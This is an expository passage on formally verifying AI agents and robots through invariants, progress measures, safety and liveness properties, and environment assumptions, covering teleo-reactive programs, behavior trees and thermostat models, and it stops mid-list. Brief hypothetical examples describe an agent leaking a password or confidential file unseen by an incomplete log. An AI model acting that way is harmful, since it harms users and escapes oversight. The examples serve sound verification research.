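# Verifying AI Agents Through Invariants, Progress Measures and Convergence Conditions

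## Proving an agent correct from its behaviour in an environment

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Testing samples only some of a system's possible runs, whereas a proof covers all of them, provided that the mathematical description it relies on matches the real system. The field grew out of work on short numerical programs in the middle of the twentieth century, and since the 1990s researchers have applied its methods to *agents*, which are systems that observe their surroundings, choose actions and carry them out in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a robot that clears a warehouse aisle and a language model connected to software that lets it send emails or change bookings.

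We can judge an ordinary program, such as a sorting routine, by comparing its input with its output. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls this functional correctness, a relation between inputs and outputs that one evaluates when the program terminates. The standard fits agents badly because many of them never terminate, and what an agent observes later depends on what it did earlier. An agent can also do harm on the way to a good final state. For example, an agent asked to free disk space may leave the disk exactly as its user wanted but send a confidential file to a stranger in the process. Agents therefore need to be judged on the whole course of events, which Foster calls behavioural correctness. Foster grants that the idea is old, since formal methods have long dealt with systems that run forever. Such systems were a special case among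 programs, but they are the normal case among agents.

Proving an agent's behaviour correct requires describing what the agent can do in each situation and how its environment can respond, then showing that every combination is acceptable. The proof does not have to explain how the agent reaches its decisions.

### The closed loop

Such a proof is about the *closed loop*, which is the agent and its environment treated as one system whose state changes step by step. Mathematically, the loop consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation s → s′, which means that the loop can pass from s to s′ in one step. A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state and follows the relation. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent runs that halt by repeating the last state forever.

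Each step combines a move by the agent with a move by the environment. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls these controllable and uncontrollable actions; a chess program controls its own moves and has to anticipate its opponent's. Because the environment may respond in several ways, a state usually has several possible successors, and the proof must cover all of them. Unpredictable agents can be handled the same way. The relation then includes every action the agent can take, so the proof holds whichever action it picks and doesn't depend on the agent's internals. For agents that make up their own plans as they go, Foster expects such a proof to be intractable in many cases, or achievable only vacuously, and recommends putting a small trusted mechanism between the agent and the world to block unsafe actions, so that the proof concerns the mechanism instead.

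The state has to contain everything the next step depends on. *Teaching Concurrency* (2016) shows why with a puzzle. Several processes are arranged in a ring. Each sets its own variable x from 0 to 1, then copies its neighbour's x into its own variable y, and stops. At the end, at least one y equals 1. The explanation has to be a fact about states that each step preserves, because a process's action depends only on the current state. It is tempting to explain the result by saying that the last process to write its y must have found a 1, but being last has no effect on what a process does.

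A proof about a closed loop depends on what the state records, so the state must also contain everything the requirement covers. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an email agent whose log records only reading and sending mail. If the agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply, the run looks correct because the leak is not in the log. In a second example, an agent acquires a resource and lends it to a helper. The same run obeys or breaks the rule against acquiring a resource twice, depending on whether the log records the release before or after the helper's work.

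Sifakis raises a different doubt, that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions as well as on its behaviour. This is a good reason to want more than a closed-loop proof, but it does not weaken the proof. If no possible step leads to a collision, the car does not collide, however the agent decides to steer.

### Invariants and progress measures

Checking every run one by one is hopeless, since there are usually infinitely many. The way out is to find a condition I on states that satisfies three requirements:

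1. Every initial state satisfies I.
2. If s satisfies I and s → s′ is any possible step, then s′ satisfies I.
3. Every state that satisfies I is safe.

A condition that meets the first two requirements is an *invariant*, and meeting the third makes it useful. Howell and Kapritsos (2022), in *Formal Verification of Systems Software*, teach the same three conditions for proving systems software correct. Many textbooks call anything that is true in every reachable state an "invariant" and a condition that every step preserves an "inductive invariant". Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, use "invariant" for the inductive kind, which is the kind a proof can use.

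The difference matters because a true statement can fail the second requirement. Surfing Complexity's *inductive invariants* (2018) gives the example of a small program with a variable i that starts at 1 or 2. The program tests whether i is greater than 0, and if it is, subtracts 1 and repeats the test, so i never drops below 0. But in a state where i is 0 and the subtraction comes next, the statement "i ≥ 0" is true, and one step later i is −1. No run reaches that state, but the second requirement applies to all states that satisfy the condition, reachable or not. Limiting it to reachable states would mean finding them first, which would again require exploring every run. The solution is a stronger condition that excludes the problem state, "i ≥ 0, and i > 0 whenever the subtraction comes next". Every step preserves this condition, and it implies the original statement. Much of the work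 in real proofs is finding such stronger conditions.

An invariant can show that a system avoids bad states, but not that it reaches its goal. Proving that it does requires a *progress measure*, a function V that assigns each state a value from a well-founded set, meaning an ordered set with no infinite strictly decreasing sequence. The natural numbers are the usual choice. The positive real numbers do not qualify, because 1, ½, ¼, … decreases forever. For every state s that satisfies the invariant I and lies outside the goal set G, every possible step s → s′ must make V(s′) smaller than V(s). Such a function is also called a variant, a ranking function or, in control theory, a Lyapunov function.

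The two together suffice. The initial state satisfies I and each step preserves it, so by induction every state of every run satisfies I and is safe. If some run never reached G, then V(s₀) > V(s₁) > V(s₂) > … would be an infinite descending sequence in a well-founded set, which is impossible. So every run reaches G.

V only has to decrease in states that satisfy I, so the invariant also supports the progress argument. Furia and colleagues point out that the invariant keeps the values of V bounded from below. An agent that gets stuck short of the goal fails the test because its run repeats one state, so V does not decrease.

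Nothing so far keeps the system in G after it arrives. *Convergence* is the stronger demand that the system reach a target set from every permitted starting state and then stay in it. To prove it, one adds the requirement that no step leads out of the target set. Furia and colleagues note that the study of dynamical systems uses "invariant" in just this sense, for a region that no trajectory leaves once inside. (Computer scientists who work on distributed systems study convergence from arbitrary states as self-stabilisation. Where the environment is random, one asks that the expected value of V fall, and the conclusion becomes one about probabilities.)

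### Ten misfiled boxes

Suppose an agent works in a storeroom where 10 boxes stand on the wrong shelves. In each step it puts one misfiled box back in its place, if there is one. Visitors then have their turn, and in every third step they put one box on a wrong shelf. The visitors are the environment. Let m be the number of misfiled boxes at the end of a step. It runs

10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0,

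so it reaches 0 at step 14. At step 15 the agent finds nothing to do, the visitors misplace a box, and m is 1 again. From then on it moves between 0 and 1 forever.

The first requirement is that there are never more than 10 misfiled boxes. The condition m ≤ 10 is true at the start. In each step the agent removes a misfiled box if there is one and visitors add at most one, so m can rise only from 0 to 1. Every step therefore preserves the condition, which makes it an invariant. The condition m ≠ 15 is also true throughout every run, but it is not an invariant, because a storeroom with 16 misfiled boxes satisfies it and can have 15 one step later. We can prove it by proving m ≤ 10, which implies it.

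The obvious progress measure is m itself, and it fails, because at step 3 the count stays at 8. The repair is to let the state remember a little more. Let p be 1 if the visitors left the shelves alone in the last step, and 0 if they did not; at the start, before any visit, set p to 1. Then take V = 2m + p. While m is above 0, a step can go one of two ways:

- The visitors do nothing. Then m falls by 1 and p becomes 1, so V changes by −1 − p and falls by at least 1.
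- The visitors misfile a box after a quiet step, or in the very first step. Then m stays the same and p drops from 1 to 0, so V falls by 1.

V starts at 21 and falls at every step until the shelves are clear. The step that clears them is a quiet one and leaves V at 1, so the agent needs at most 20 steps. Deriving this bound required no simulation. The agent takes exactly 14 steps on this schedule.

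The calculation assumes only that the visitors misfile at most one box in a step and never do so in two consecutive steps. This is the proof's *environment assumption*, meaning what it assumes about the environment's behaviour. The result holds for any visitor behaviour that satisfies this assumption, so the visitors need not come every third step or follow any schedule. The invariant m ≤ 10 requires only that the visitors misfile at most one box per step.

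If the visitors misfile a box in every step, m stays at 10 forever. The proof fails when p is 0, because the visitors act again and V does not fall. The invariant still holds because its own assumption is still true. If the visitors misfile two boxes per step, that assumption is false too, and m is 11 after the first step.

| What the visitors do | Never more than 10 misfiled | Count reaches 0 | Count reaches 0 and stays there | Count enters {0, 1} and stays there |
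|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | At step 10 | True | From step 9 |
| Misfile one box every third step | True | At step 14 | False | From step 13 |
| Misfile one box every step | True | Never | False | Never |
| Misfile two boxes every step | False from step 1 | Never | False | Never |

In the second row, the agent succeeds without converging. It reaches the goal of an orderly storeroom, but the storeroom does not stay orderly. Convergence holds for the larger target "at most one misfiled box", because V ensures that the count falls to 0 or 1, and it stays there since the agent clears the shelves before the visitors add at most one box. People who specify agents often have to choose a larger target like this, since an active environment can disturb a perfect state at any moment.

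An agent can finish its task even when a progress measure fails. If the visitors misfiled boxes in steps 1 and 2 and then left for good, V would stay the same at step 2, but the agent would still finish. Proving this would require a different measure or a better description of the visitors.

### Safety, liveness and the environment assumption

The first column of results in the table concerns a *safety property*, which states that something bad never happens. The next concerns a *liveness property*, which states that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define these terms exactly by treating a property as a set of runs. It is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies it. For example, once 11 boxes are misfiled, the run has broken the rule whatever comes next. It is a liveness property if every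 finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. For example, the shelves might still become orderly later, however long they have been in disorder.

A log of a run can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. Someone who watched the third storeroom for a thousand steps would see 10 misfiled boxes at every step, but would still need an argument about the visitors to conclude that the count will never reach 0. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. For example, a log can refute "the count reaches 0 within 20 steps" because by step 20 it shows whether the count has reached 0.

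Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples requires that an event of one kind eventually happen and that only events of another kind precede it. Requirements on agents often have this form. A *reach-avoid property*, for example, requires a robot to reach a target set without first entering an unsafe one. Safety calls for an invariance argument and liveness for a well-foundedness argument, so the theorem explains why so many proofs use both. Sifakis similarly distinguishes a self-driving car's invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, from its transient ones, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, and holds that an agent must pursue both together.

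Neither part means much without the environment assumption. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1990) writes a specification as "E implies M", meaning that the system guarantees M if its environment satisfies E. The paper stresses that E is an assumption and not a constraint. A specification may assume that a user never presses two keys at once, but no program can enforce this. If the environment violates E during a run, that run satisfies "E implies M" whatever the system does. So when the visitors break their pattern, the proof remains valid but no longer gives any information about the shelves.

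Abadi and Lamport add that specifications with only safety properties are unsatisfying, because a system that does nothing fulfils them. This is true of properties that only the system's own actions can violate, such as "the agent never damages a box". But if the environment can also violate a safety property, the agent may have to act to preserve it. In the storeroom, for example, an idle agent would let the visitors raise the count to 11 at step 3.

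Assumptions need particular care when one agent's environment contains another agent. Abadi and Lamport consider two components wired to each other. The first never sends a 1 provided that it never receives a 2, and the second never sends a 2 provided that it never receives a 1. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, so the reasoning is circular, but it correctly concludes that neither signal ever appears. The same reasoning fails if each component instead guarantees that it will eventually send its signal provided that it eventually receives the other's, because both can wait forever without violating their guarantees. The paper's main theorem permits this kind of circular argument when the environment assumptions are safety properties and certain other conditions hold. The assumption that visitors never misfile boxes in two steps running is a safety property, but the assumption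 that a colleague will eventually answer is not.

### From Turing's routine to interacting processes

These ideas are almost as old as the stored-program computer. In *Checking a large routine*, a talk at the inaugural conference of Cambridge's EDSAC machine, Turing (1949) compared checking a program to checking a long sum. If someone writes down the total of each column, a checker can verify the columns separately and in any order. Similarly, the programmer should write down assertions about the states that the machine can reach, so that the checker can verify them one at a time. To show that the program stops, the programmer should name a quantity that will "decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". Turing's example was a program that computes n! by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. The quantity he offered for it was 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where r and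 s keep track of the two loops and k marks the place in the program. He also suggested using an infinite ordinal instead. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reads the ordinal as a dictionary order, in which the next pair of numbers matters only if the first pair are equal. The huge powers of 2 imitate that order with a single integer, as the 2 in 2m + p does for the boxes. Turing also saw that such a quantity can bound the running time.

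Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned the idea into a general method. Floyd attached a proposition to every connection in a program's flowchart and required that if the proposition before a command was true, the one after it would be true too. To prove termination, Floyd used a function whose values lie in a well-ordered set and decrease at each command. This proved "a global property of a flowchart, by local arguments". Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, recast the method as logical rules for program text. The rule for loops is the invariant condition, which says that if the loop's body preserves P, then P is still true when the loop ends. Hoare acknowledged that the rules gave no way to prove that a program ends, because they included no progress measure.

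The decisive step for agents was extending proofs to programs that share an environment with others. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, applied Floyd's assertions to several processes running at once, where the others can change the state between any two actions of a given process. Alpern and Schneider credit that paper with the first description of safety and liveness.

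### Why checking is easier than deciding

No procedure can take any agent and environment and report whether the agent is correct. The reason goes back to another of Turing's results, his 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses the procedure to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if the program halts and halting if it runs forever. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

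The result also applies to agents. For any program, we can build an agent that runs the program to its end and only then starts refiling boxes, in a storeroom without visitors. The agent succeeds if and only if the program halts, so a procedure that could decide success for all agents could also decide halting for all programs. The same argument applies to safety if the agent smashes a box after the program ends instead of refiling one.

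This limit rules out a single method that gives the correct answer for every agent, but it still allows tools that sometimes return "unknown" and proofs about particular agents. If the closed loop has finitely many states, exhaustive search settles the question in principle, though there may be far too many states to search in practice.

An invariant or a progress measure is a *certificate*: a function or proof object that, once checked, establishes a property of the closed loop. Finding one may take insight, luck or a great deal of computation, but checking it involves only single steps, which for 2m + p took two lines of arithmetic. Checking can be harder when the condition on one step is an arithmetic statement that no procedure is sure to settle, or when a large neural network chooses the action, since analysing even one step can then take a lot of computation. The check does not depend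 on where the certificate came from, so a guess, a search program or a neural network can supply the function V, and if V passes, the proof is as valid as one that a mathematician worked out by hand.

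## Robots that fetch and clear: progress through an ordered list of rules

The storeroom agent had only one action to choose, but a robot that has to cross a room and pick something up needs several actions in a workable order, and people may rearrange the room while it works. Nils Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994) proposed a way of programming such robots in which the layout of the program suggests a proof that it succeeds. "Teleo" refers to the goal, and "reactive" refers to the robot's response to changing surroundings.

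A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂, …, Kₘ → aₘ. Each K is a condition on the robot's sensor readings or its model of the world, and each a is an action. At every moment the robot carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. Actions can be *durative*, meaning they have no built-in end. For example, "move" drives the robot forward for as long as its condition remains the first true one. The robot therefore has to re-evaluate all conditions continuously, and Nilsson recommended the method only where events are slow compared with the time this takes.

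His program *goto* drives a robot to a location with three rules:

1. If the robot is at the location, do nothing.
2. If it is heading towards the location, move.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

A robot that faces the wrong way rotates until rule 2 applies, then drives until rule 1 applies. If someone changes the destination during the drive, rule 2's condition becomes false and the robot immediately starts rotating, with no extra code for this case.

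Nilsson's main example is a simulated robot that has to grab a bar lying on the floor. The robot must approach along the bar's midline, the line that crosses the bar's centre at right angles.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is grabbing the bar | None |
| 2 | It is within reach of the bar's centre and facing the bar | Grab |
| 3 | It is on the midline and facing the bar | Move |
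| 4 | It is on the midline | Rotate |
| 5 | It is facing a suitable part of the midline | Move |
| 6 | Always true | Rotate |

The robot can start in any position. It begins at rule 6 and moves up the list as it turns towards the midline, drives to it, turns towards the bar, drives up to the bar and grabs it.

### Why the rule number should fall

Programmers write such a list backwards from the goal, which is K₁. Each Kᵢ below it should be the weakest condition (the one true in the most states) from which continuing aᵢ eventually makes some higher condition Kⱼ true, with j < i. Nilsson calls Kᵢ the *regression* of Kⱼ through aᵢ. A program has the *regression property* if every rule below the first fits this description. It is *complete* if at least one condition is true in every state. Giving the last rule a condition that is always true guarantees this. A program with both properties is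 *universal*.

Nilsson then says it is "easy to see" that a universal program always achieves its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors. He gives no proof, but the intended one probably uses V, the number of the first rule whose condition is true.

1. Completeness ensures that V always has a value between 1 and m.
2. If V = i and i > 1, the robot carries out aᵢ, and by the regression property some Kⱼ with j < i eventually becomes true.
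3. The first true rule is then rule j or one above it, so V has fallen below i.
4. V can fall at most m − 1 times, so it reaches 1, and K₁ is true.

V falls only when the robot changes rules, so it stays the same during a long drive. A full progress measure therefore needs a second quantity that falls during the current action, such as the number of time steps until the drive ends. The pair then falls in dictionary order, as Turing's quantity did for nested loops. For movements, control engineers usually use a Lyapunov function as the second quantity.

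### When a condition lapses too early

Step 2 takes for granted that Kᵢ stays true until Kⱼ becomes true. Suppose a robot stands on a straight track 6 metres from its charger, and 4 metres from the charger there is a dip from which the charger is out of view. The robot moves 1 metre per step and has three rules:

1. If docked, do nothing.
2. If the charger is in view, drive forward.
3. Otherwise, reverse.

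The robot's distance from the charger runs 6, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, … and V runs 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …, so it never docks, even though its sensors are accurate and its motors work. Each action would also succeed if it continued, since driving forward leads to the charger and reversing out of the dip brings the charger into view.

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, describe this failure in general terms and call Nilsson's proof incomplete. They replace his condition with a "stronger regression property", which requires aᵢ to make some higher Kⱼ true and Kᵢ to hold as an invariant until then.

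Nilsson's 1994 paper warns that if the condition for an action is too restrictive, the action itself is likely to make it false, but adds that programs with the regression property contain no such conditions. *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture* (Nilsson, 2001) explains that this is because the *weakest* suitable condition remains true until the action succeeds. This is correct, because if continuing an action from one state leads to Kⱼ, then continuing it from any later state on the way also does, so the weakest condition covers those states too. On the track, the weakest condition for driving forward includes the dip, but "the charger is in view" excludes it. The program therefore lacks the regression property and is not a counterexample to Nilsson's claim.

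Colledanchise and Ögren are therefore objecting to a looser reading, in which aᵢ only has to lead to Kⱼ. But programmers can easily end up with that reading, because a robot can test only what its sensors and model provide, and the weakest condition may not be available. The stronger property is better to check because it applies to whatever condition the programmer wrote.

Later work included the repair in proofs about behavior trees, a widely used type of robot controller that also constantly re-evaluates its conditions. Colledanchise and Ögren showed that a behavior tree can reproduce any teleo-reactive program. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) divides the states into numbered regions and proves convergence if every transition leads to a later region or to success and the system never stays in one region forever. This is Nilsson's argument with the numbering reversed and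 the missing assumption stated. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) applies the same requirement to each part of a tree. Each part must have a region of states that the system never leaves while that part is in control, and from anywhere in that region the system must reach a goal region within a fixed time.

### An environment that moves the bar

Suppose someone drags the bar across the room whenever the robot comes within reach. V runs 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 6, … and the robot never grabs the bar. This can happen even if the program is universal by Nilsson's definition, the sensors are accurate and the motors work perfectly. Nilsson's claim excludes only errors of sensing and execution, so it also needs the assumption that nobody else changes the world at the wrong moment.

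Nilsson expected interference, but he argued that setbacks would only delay the robot, provided its actions "usually" achieve their normal effects. In a footnote, he declined to define "usually" more precisely but mentioned that a probabilistic analysis would be possible. He added that a proof of correctness would have to make assumptions about the environment, since some environments might be so "malevolent" that no agent could achieve its goals.

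The experiments could not establish how much interference teleo-reactive programs can tolerate. Nilsson's group ran them on a real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors. The robot followed walls and corridors despite extreme range errors and deliberate attempts to confuse it, but this robustness also hid mistakes. Nilsson noted that programs sometimes worked rather well before they were fully debugged, and that the remaining errors might not appear until a larger program used the faulty one. A good test run is therefore weak evidence that every rule has the regression property.

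*Representing Robot Task Plans as Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems* (Paxton, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) gives a probabilistic analysis of a close relative of Nilsson's lists. In a chain of N actions, suppose each action brings about the condition for the next with probability at least p, where p is above 0. The robot then reaches its goal with probability 1, and the expected number of transitions is at most N/pᴺ. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every failure sends the robot back to the start of the chain. The bar-grabbing robot has five rules that act. If each succeeds nine times out of ten, the bound is 5/0.9⁵, or about 8.5 transitions, compared with 5 if nothing goes wrong. If each succeeds only half the time, the bound rises to 160 transitions.

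Paxton and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated robot that put objects in a kitchen drawer. In some trials, they pushed the drawer partly or fully shut once, 5 seconds after the robot had first opened it. A controller that could only follow its steps in order failed every time this happened, whereas the reactive one always succeeded, taking 78 seconds on average, compared with 52 without the push. The theorem covers occasional setbacks like this one, but not a person who moves the bar at every attempt, because the probability of a successful grab is then 0.

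### Rely conditions

In *Reasoning about Goal-Directed Real-Time Teleo-Reactive Programs*, Dongol, Hayes and Robinson (2014) state what the environment must do without using probabilities. They use a *rely condition*, an assumption written in the same logic as the rest of the proof.

Because the actions take time, the logic's formulas describe intervals. A formula can state that a condition is true throughout an interval, at its start, or immediately after it. The basic statement, {r} P {q}, means that the guarantee q holds over every interval in which the rely condition r holds and the robot follows program P. The rely condition may not mention the program's own outputs, such as wheel speed, so a proof can't assume the robot's success by assuming how it moves.

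For progress, the guarantee is that the goal becomes true during the interval or immediately after it, provided that the interval lasts at least L. Their central theorem splits such a statement into smaller ones. Let the program consist of a first rule c → M followed by the remaining rules S, and let g be the goal. Then the program reaches g within L₁ + L₂ if three things are true under the rely condition:

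- While c and g are both false, S makes one of them true within L₁.
- While c is true and g is false, M makes g true within L₂.
- While M runs, c stays true until g becomes true.

If c is true at the start, the third statement keeps it true and the second gives the goal within L₂. If c is false, the first statement adds at most L₁ before the robot gets that far. The third statement is the one missing from the loose reading of regression. (The theorem also needs an assumption that c does not switch between true and false infinitely often in a finite time.)

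The first statement has the same form as the original, with "c or g" as its goal, so one can apply the theorem again to S, and to M if M is itself a list of rules. This continues until every statement is about a single basic action. Dongol and colleagues wrote a short Prolog program to do the splitting.

### The can-clearing robot

The example robot takes cans from a table to a depot. It can rotate, drive forward, and open and close its grippers. It "sees" an object when its front sensor points straight at it. The original program uses nested lists, which come to eight rules when written out. The last column gives the longest time each action may need.

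| Rule | First true condition | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A can is in the depot, and the robot is elsewhere or has its grippers fully open | None | – |
| 2 | A can is in the depot | Open grippers | G |
| 3 | The robot holds a can and sees the depot | Drive forward | F |
| 4 | It holds a can | Rotate | E |
| 5 | It sees and touches a can | Close grippers | D |
| 6 | It sees a can and its grippers are fully open | Drive forward | C |
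| 7 | It sees a can | Open grippers | B |
| 8 | Always true | Rotate | A |

The goal is the condition of rule 1. Dongol and colleagues set out to prove that if a can is on the table at the start, the robot reaches this goal within some time L, under a rely condition they initially left blank. The Prolog program returned L = A + B + C + D + E + F + G, along with seven obligations to make progress and six to maintain a condition. Rule 8 has no obligation to maintain its condition because that condition cannot become false.

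The progress obligation for rule 6 requires that if the robot drives forward for time C while it sees a can, with its grippers open and the depot empty, it ends up touching a can. The maintenance obligation requires that it keep seeing a can, with its grippers open, until it touches one. Both obligations are also met if the depot stops being empty, since someone else may deliver a can first.

They then filled in the rely condition by trying to prove each obligation and adding what was missing. Rule 8 took three attempts. Rotating reveals a can only if some can stays where it is, so they first assumed that in every interval some can on the table stays still. This is too strong, because the table may be empty. They next assumed it only for intervals that begin with a can on the table. This is still too strong, because it forbids the robot from carrying off the last can. The version they kept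 applies only while the robot sees no can. The full rely condition has five parts:

| What the environment must do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The sensors report the true state without delay | The robot rotates past a can without stopping |
| If there is a can on the table and the robot sees none for an interval, at least one can stays still throughout it | Someone keeps every can out of the sensor's line, and the robot rotates forever |
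| A can that the robot sees but does not hold stays still | The robot drives to a spot that the can has left |
| The depot stays still | The robot turns or drives without ever delivering its can |
| A can that the robot holds does not escape its grip, and a can at the depot stays there while the robot is at the depot and opening its grippers | The robot goes back to looking for a can |

The time for a full turn is enough for each of A and E. The longest distance the robot may have to drive, divided by its speed, is enough for each of C and F. The time the grippers need to go from fully closed to fully open is enough for each of B, D and G. (For opening, the paper gives the current gap divided by the gripper speed, which is too short if the grippers start nearly closed.) If a turn takes 10 seconds, the longest drive 20 and the grippers 2, then L is 2 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 2 = 66 seconds.

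The third part of the rely condition excludes the person who keeps moving the bar. It still allows occasional interruptions, as Nilsson hoped, because the rely condition only has to hold for one interval of length L. This robot chooses its actions from current readings alone, so the interval can begin at any moment when there is a can on the table, whatever happened before. People may interfere as often as they like, and the robot will still deliver a can once they leave it alone for 66 seconds. This 66-second requirement replaces the vague "usually". If someone moves a can in front of the robot every minute, the proof no longer applies.

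The theorem does not establish convergence. If a conveyor belt takes the can out of the depot, the condition of rule 1 becomes false and the robot starts looking for another can, as its designers intended.

The assumption about sensors is the hardest to meet. In the paper's definition, the robot sees a can only when its heading exactly equals the can's direction, which happens for a single instant during a rotation. A real robot samples its sensors at intervals, so it would almost never take a reading at that instant. At 10 seconds per turn and ten readings per second, for example, it turns 3.6 degrees between readings. Dongol and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is idealised, with instant stops and perfectly straight drives, and report that proving progress with sampled sensors was difficult.

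### TeleoR: separating beliefs from the world

The can-clearing proof describes the robot's readings and the real positions of the cans together, and assumes that they agree. *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs* (Clark, Dongol and Robinson, 2019) describes them separately. It uses TeleoR, a later programming language based on Nilsson's rules. A TeleoR agent has a *belief store*, a database of facts derived from its latest sensor readings, such as "there is a bottle, near, in the centre of view". The rules test only this database. A state of the closed loop consists of the world that the robot senses, the resulting beliefs, and the world after the robot has started its next action.

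Their example is a robot that has to get close to a bottle. Its last rule tells it to turn right on the spot when it sees no bottle, and they prove that this rule leads to a higher one. The proof links beliefs and world through four assumptions:

- **Action:** when the belief store records the turning action, the robot really rotates at the corresponding speed, and when it records no moving action, the robot does not drive forward.
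- **Continuity:** nothing changes these speeds between one step and the next.
- **Physics:** if the robot keeps rotating on the spot until a bottle is in front of it, a bottle will eventually be in front of it.
- **Sensing:** the belief store contains a bottle exactly when a bottle is in front of the robot.

Suppose that the robot never believes that it sees a bottle. Then the last rule stays active forever, and by the first two assumptions the robot rotates forever. By the third, a bottle is eventually in front of it, and by the fourth, the belief store then records that the robot sees a bottle. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot eventually believes that it sees a bottle, and a higher rule takes over.

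The proof depends mostly on the physical assumption, which is nearly the conclusion itself. The assumption also covers an empty table, where it amounts to assuming that someone will put a bottle there. This rule is also the easiest to prove, since its condition is always true. Because the result is stated in ordinary temporal logic, it says that a bottle appears eventually, with no deadline like the 66 seconds above.

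Engineers can change one assumption at a time. If the wheels slip, for example, the action assumption can become "within 10 per cent of the intended speed". The physical assumption must then cover that range of speeds for the proof to hold, but the rules and the sensing assumption stay the same. Changing assumptions does not help if someone takes the bottle away whenever the robot gets close. The robot "will doggedly chase the bottle until its battery runs out", as Clark and colleagues write.

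Language models can now write such rules for programmers. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) had a language-model coding agent program a humanoid robot to greet visitors and to guard a location. The agent wrote continuously evaluated condition-action rules in a scripting language called PLAYFUL, and the researchers name Nilsson's programs among the foundations of this approach. The agent produced working behaviours from short descriptions, but at first it put about half of the decision logic, 41 of 81 elements, into ordinary Python code outside the rules. With design guidelines, that share fell to 19 of 95. A check of the rules alone would miss any decisions made in the Python code. Even if all the logic were in the rules, Nilsson's proof would not carry over directly, because the order of PLAYFUL rules has no meaning,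 since the robot recomputes their priorities as it runs, and a behaviour such as greeting visitors has no final goal for a rule number to count down to.

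## A thermostat and a soccer robot: convergence shown with invariants and Lyapunov functions

A thermostat has no final goal to count down to either. It has to bring a room to the right temperature and keep it there, and the temperature changes smoothly instead of in steps. Ying Zhang and Alan Mackworth, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, developed a proof method for such agents in the 1990s. In *Will the Robot Do the Right Thing?* (1992), they asked what the right thing is and how a designer can guarantee that the robot will do it. They answered that the designer should model the robot together with its environment, state separately how the whole should behave, and prove that the model behaves that way.

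### Controller, body and environment

The model in *A Formal Approach to Agent Design* (Mackworth and Zhang, 2003) consists of a controller, a body and an environment. In the thermostat example, these are the switch, the furnace and the room. The controller acts directly on the body but can affect the environment only through the body.

Each part is a *transduction*, a function from the history of its inputs to the history of its outputs, in which the output at any time depends only on inputs up to that time. If u stands for the controller's commands over time, x for the body's behaviour and y for the environment's, then

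x = P(u, y), u = C(x, y), y = E(x).

A *constraint net* is a network of such functions, and its behaviour is the solution of the equations. Some parts can change continuously while others change in steps or react to events, so one net can contain both a switch and a slowly warming room. The temperature depends on all three equations together.

The complete net has no outside inputs, so a draught affects the proof only if the designer has included it in E. The designer also does the reasoning. Mackworth and Zhang point out that much of it can happen outside the agent, so even a device as simple as a thermostat can have a correctness proof.

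### Stable, recurrent and bad states

Zhang and Mackworth state requirements with *∀-automata*, which Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli introduced in 1987 for concurrent programs. Such an automaton is a diagram of states. As the closed loop runs, the automaton moves between its states according to which conditions are true. The designer marks some of its states as *stable* and some as *recurrent*, and the rest are *bad*. A run of the loop is acceptable if the automaton either visits some recurrent state infinitely often or eventually stays among the stable states forever. If the diagram allows several paths for the same run, every path must pass this test, which is why the name includes ∀, the symbol for "for all".

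Many requirements need only two automaton states, one for when a condition G is true and one for when it is false. In the formulas below, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

| Requirement | State while G is true | State while G is false |
|---|---|---|
| G is eventually true for good (◇□G) | Stable | Bad |
| G is true again and again, forever (□◇G) | Recurrent | Bad |
| G is never false (□G) | Stable | Bad, with no way back |

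In the first two rows, a run can spend time in the "bad" state and still be acceptable, so "bad" does not have to mean dangerous.

*Timed* ∀-automata add deadlines. The designer can limit how long the automaton stays continuously in one state, and how much time it spends in bad states between visits to recurrent ones. They still cannot express some requirements. Zhang and Mackworth's *Formal Specification of Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems* (2000) gives the example of using as little energy as possible over time. The automata do not cover probabilities either, although the paper suggests requiring a certain percentage of runs to pass instead of all of them.

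### The proof recipe

Control engineers had long used *Lyapunov functions*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, to prove that a system settles down. A swinging pendulum with friction is a typical case. Its energy never rises and keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still, so we know where the pendulum ends up without solving its equations of motion. Zhang (1994), in *A Foundation for the Design and Analysis of Robotic Systems and Behaviors*, combined this technique with Manna and Pnueli's proof rules. For a system that moves in steps, the proof needs three things:

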